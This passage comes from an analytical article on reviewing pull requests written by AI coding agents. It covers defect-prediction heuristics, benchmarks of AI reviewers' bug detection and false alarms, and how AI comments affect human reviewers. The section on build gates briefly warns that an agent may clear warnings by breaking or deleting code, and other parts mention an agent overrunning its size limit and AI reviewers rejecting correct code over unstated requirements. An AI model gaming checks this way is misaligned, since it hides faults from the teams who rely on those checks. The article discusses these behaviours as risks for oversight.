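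A flag also can't make up for growth in the number of changes. If the agents' output doubles to 2,000 changes, 200 of them defective, and reading time stays the same, the team misses 160 defective changes even with the better flag. Before the increase, it missed 80 by reading at random.

The 10% defect rate is invented, and real rates depend on how a defect is defined. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 4.5% of agents' merged changes introduced a fault that a later pull request fixed within 30 days. Some fixes take longer, so the true rate is probably higher.

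### What size and file types predict

Predicting how much work a change will make for reviewers is much easier than predicting whether it is defective. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,707 pull requests by agents and labelled the top fifth by number of reviews and comments "high cost". Its model used facts available at submission, such as the number of lines added, the file types and the length of the description.

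When tested on later pull requests, the model had an AUC of 0.96, and the 20% it ranked highest included 69% of the high-cost ones. Most of the model's performance came from size, since a count of changed lines alone reached an AUC of 0.93. On repositories absent from its training data, the model's AUC fell to 0.83 and the line count's to 0.65. Older defect predictors can also be much weaker on new projects.

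In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the actual number of comments, which is harder, and had less success. Their model explained 20% of the variation in comment counts (R² = 0.20) and 12% of the variation in time to merge. The amount of code changed was among the most useful inputs. Much of the remaining variation probably depends on things a pull request doesn't show, such as who is available to review it.

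They also predicted whether maintainers would accept a pull request. The lengths of the title and description mattered more than most measures of size. The best model's F1 score was 0.958, but always guessing "merged" scored 0.957, because maintainers merged 92% of the pull requests. The model's AUC of 0.676 means it ranked them somewhat better than chance. That ability may not last, since an agent can write a long description for any change with almost no effort.

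Review effort and acceptance don't measure defects, since a large, sound change can need a long discussion and a small, faulty one can be merged without comment. In Dao and colleagues' data, 28.3% of agents' pull requests merged within a minute. Their median size was 68 changed lines, too many to review properly in that time. These pull requests count as low effort because nobody examined them, whether or not the code is correct.

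Dao and colleagues suggest letting simple changes through quickly, flagging those that add more than 500 lines, and rejecting complex ones without a plan. This could save reviewers time, but a team that treated low predicted effort as a sign of safety could be badly wrong. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent-written changes that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review than the others and received fewer reviews and comments.

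That pattern partly reflects differences between projects. Among changes of similar size in the same repository, those with more reviews and comments were more likely to need a fix. The clearest signal was the number of commits in the pull request, with ten times as many commits associated with 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. Few pull requests differ by that much, but under the same model, having three commits rather than one is associated with about 1.7 times the odds. The number of commits is final only when the change is ready to merge, so reviewers can use it to decide whether to take a last look, but not to prioritize changes as they arrive.

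### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Developers already use AI to help with review, but seldom to choose what to review. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, but 13% used it to prioritize between pull requests.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had found and fixed. In half the cases a human reviewer had caught it before the merge, and in the other half someone had reported it afterwards. The AI reviewers saw the project as it stood at the time and weren't told there was a bug. The table shows how often an AI reviewer's five most serious comments included the known bug.

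| Model | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found after merging | Average cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 |

The results for bugs found after merging are more impressive, because the original review had missed those bugs. Across both groups, Opus 5 found 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. Agents built on newer models probably find even more.

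Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark. This number follows largely from how they built the benchmark. It counts all the bugs that human reviewers had caught, which make up half the benchmark, plus 64.2% of the rest. The benchmark omits bugs that nobody has found, so the true share could be lower.

The agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. The odds of catching a bug were about half as high in bug fixes as in changes that added a feature. The odds were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run.

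Detection also dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two very large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be because the models had seen the open-source projects in training, though Yang and colleagues don't test this.

The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so few of their failures came from looking in the wrong place. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one change to the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. A confident description may mislead an AI reviewer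 much as polished code may mislead a person.

High complexity may be a sign that a review is unreliable. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly predicted the output of 94% of low-complexity functions but only 53% of high-complexity ones. That model is old, but Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in human reviewers. A complex change may therefore need a second reviewer or more tests.

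### Why false alarms decide the value of AI review

Every change in Yang and colleagues' benchmark contains a known bug, so the results measure recall but not how an agent treats bug-free changes. Opus 5 made about six comments per change. At that rate, someone would have to read around 6,000 comments for the 1,000 pull requests in the example.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured false alarms on short programs. They gave five models a task description with either a correct or a faulty program, and asked whether the program met the description. The models couldn't run tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when it had to answer only yes or no, and 36% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. GPT-4o's rate rose from 26% to 73%. The longer prompt also made both models less likely to accept faulty programs, but they rarely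 accepted them even with the shorter one.

On MBPP, Sonnet 4.5 rejected about 60% of the correct programs with either prompt. Some of those rejections may be defensible, because MBPP's one-line descriptions leave many details unspecified. But in 14% of all wrong rejections across the models, the main reason given was that the code broke an unstated requirement.

The next table shows how much this matters for triage, assuming an AI reviewer flags 72 of the 100 defective changes (close to Opus 5's detection rate) and the team again has time to read 200 of the 1,000 changes.

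| Sound changes wrongly flagged | All changes flagged | Lift | Defective changes among the 200 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 162 | 4.4 | 73 |
| 36% | 396 | 1.8 | 36 |
| 60% | 612 | 1.2 | 24 |

AI review would be a far better guide than any of the classic heuristics if its false-alarm rate were 10%, but barely better than choosing at random if the rate were 60%. The two higher rates are close to Sonnet 4.5's false-alarm rates on HumanEval and MBPP, and the best current models may do much better on real pull requests. A team can estimate its own AI reviewer's rate by running it on a few hundred older changes that have caused no trouble and counting how many it flags as serious.

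### What happens when people read the AI's comments

AI comments also affect how people review. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with planted problems, sometimes with a GPT-4 review to start from and sometimes without one.

| | No AI review | Review by GPT-4 | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
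| Average problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

With GPT-4's help, developers reported more problems but no more of the planted ones. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted problems averaged 2.2, while the additional ones from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. There was no sign that AI review saved time, though the differences in time were not statistically significant.

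GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who started from them found few others. Their comments also covered fewer distinct lines, mostly ones GPT-4 had pointed out. For the last column, the researchers gave participants a complete list of the problems and told them an AI had written it, and the developers kept nearly everything on it. These results suggest that people who start from an AI review find roughly what the AI found. Current agents find much more than GPT-4 did, so their comments would probably help more, but a person who reads them first may still miss what the agent missed. The researchers recommend reading the code first and using the AI's review as a further check.

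### Choosing between the options

| Option | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Block changes that have warnings of definite faults | Seconds of computing time | Good for crashes and failed builds, weak for wrong results and security flaws |
| Limit the size of changes | Low, but leaves more changes to handle | Indirect: AI reviewers miss more bugs in large changes |
| Write tests independently of the agent | Skilled work on every task | Indirect: added tests exposed many wrong patches |
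| AI review | Up to about $3 and ten minutes per change | Good on bugs found, poor on false alarms |
| Human reading | The scarcest time a team has | Accuracy on agent-written code unmeasured |

A gate should include only warnings that nearly always mean a fault, such as an undefined variable or a call to a function that doesn't exist. It should leave out style rules and noisy security rules, because an agent may clear their warnings by breaking or deleting the code that caused them. Passing the gate is no reason to skip reviewing a change, since most wrong results trigger no warning.

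A size limit on agent-written changes needs a tool to enforce it. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent at Bloomberg that makes small improvements to existing code. Its instructions set a limit of ten lines, but the median change was 37 lines and the largest was 168. Developers accepted 32 of the agent's 39 pull requests, 28 of them without further commits. Smaller changes are individually easier to review, but splitting a feature into ten parts doesn't reduce the total code, and it can hide a fault in how the parts fit together.

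Independent tests can help catch misread requirements, which the other automatic checks handle worst. An agent that thinks a student passes only by scoring above the pass mark will write `>` in `count_passes`, and may then test it with scores of 49 and 51 against a mark of 50. Both tests pass. Someone who works from the requirement, without seeing the code, is more likely to test a score of exactly 50. No study appears to have compared tests written by a separate author with those written by the coding agent. But about a fifth of the SWE-bench patches that had passed the original tests failed Yu and colleagues' stronger ones, so better tests can find faults that a team would otherwise merge. Jin and Chen also propose checking AI reviewers by running tests on both the original code and the reviewer's suggested fix.

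AI review is cheap enough to run on every change. At Opus 5's price, reviewing all 1,000 changes in the example would cost about $3,000. GPT-5.6 Luna found 78% as many bugs for 21% of the price, which may be enough for small, routine changes. Asking Opus 4.8 for a more comprehensive list of problems raised detection by nearly six percentage points at about 1.1 times the cost, but doing the same with Opus 5 made almost no difference. AI review also takes up people's time. Cihan and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that developers at one company acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close pull requests.

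Reviewers should first read the code where mistakes would be most expensive. Suppose a change to a payment system has a 5% chance of a defect that would cost $100,000, and a change to an internal report has a 20% chance of one that would cost $1,000. The expected losses are $5,000 and $200, so the payment change should be read first even though it is only a quarter as likely to have a defect. The heuristics rarely separate changes by more than a factor of two in risk, while the cost of a failure can vary a thousandfold. Teams can also judge that cost more easily than the risk, often from which files a change touches. They can then use size, complexity and AI comments to help decide which of the high-cost changes to read first.

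Yang and colleagues similarly think the evidence is strong enough for agents to work without human supervision only on narrow, low-consequence changes. For all other changes, they want an accountable person to make the final decision, preferably someone other than the person who assigned the task, because whoever assigned it may share the agent's misunderstanding of the requirement.

A team should still read some low-risk changes, chosen at random. If it spends 20 of its 200 reads this way instead of on changes with a flag whose lift is 2, it can expect to miss about two more defects per batch. But the random reads let it estimate how many defects get past its checks and whether its flags do better than chance. Twenty changes are far too few for a reliable estimate, so the team would have to combine many batches and start again when it switches agents.
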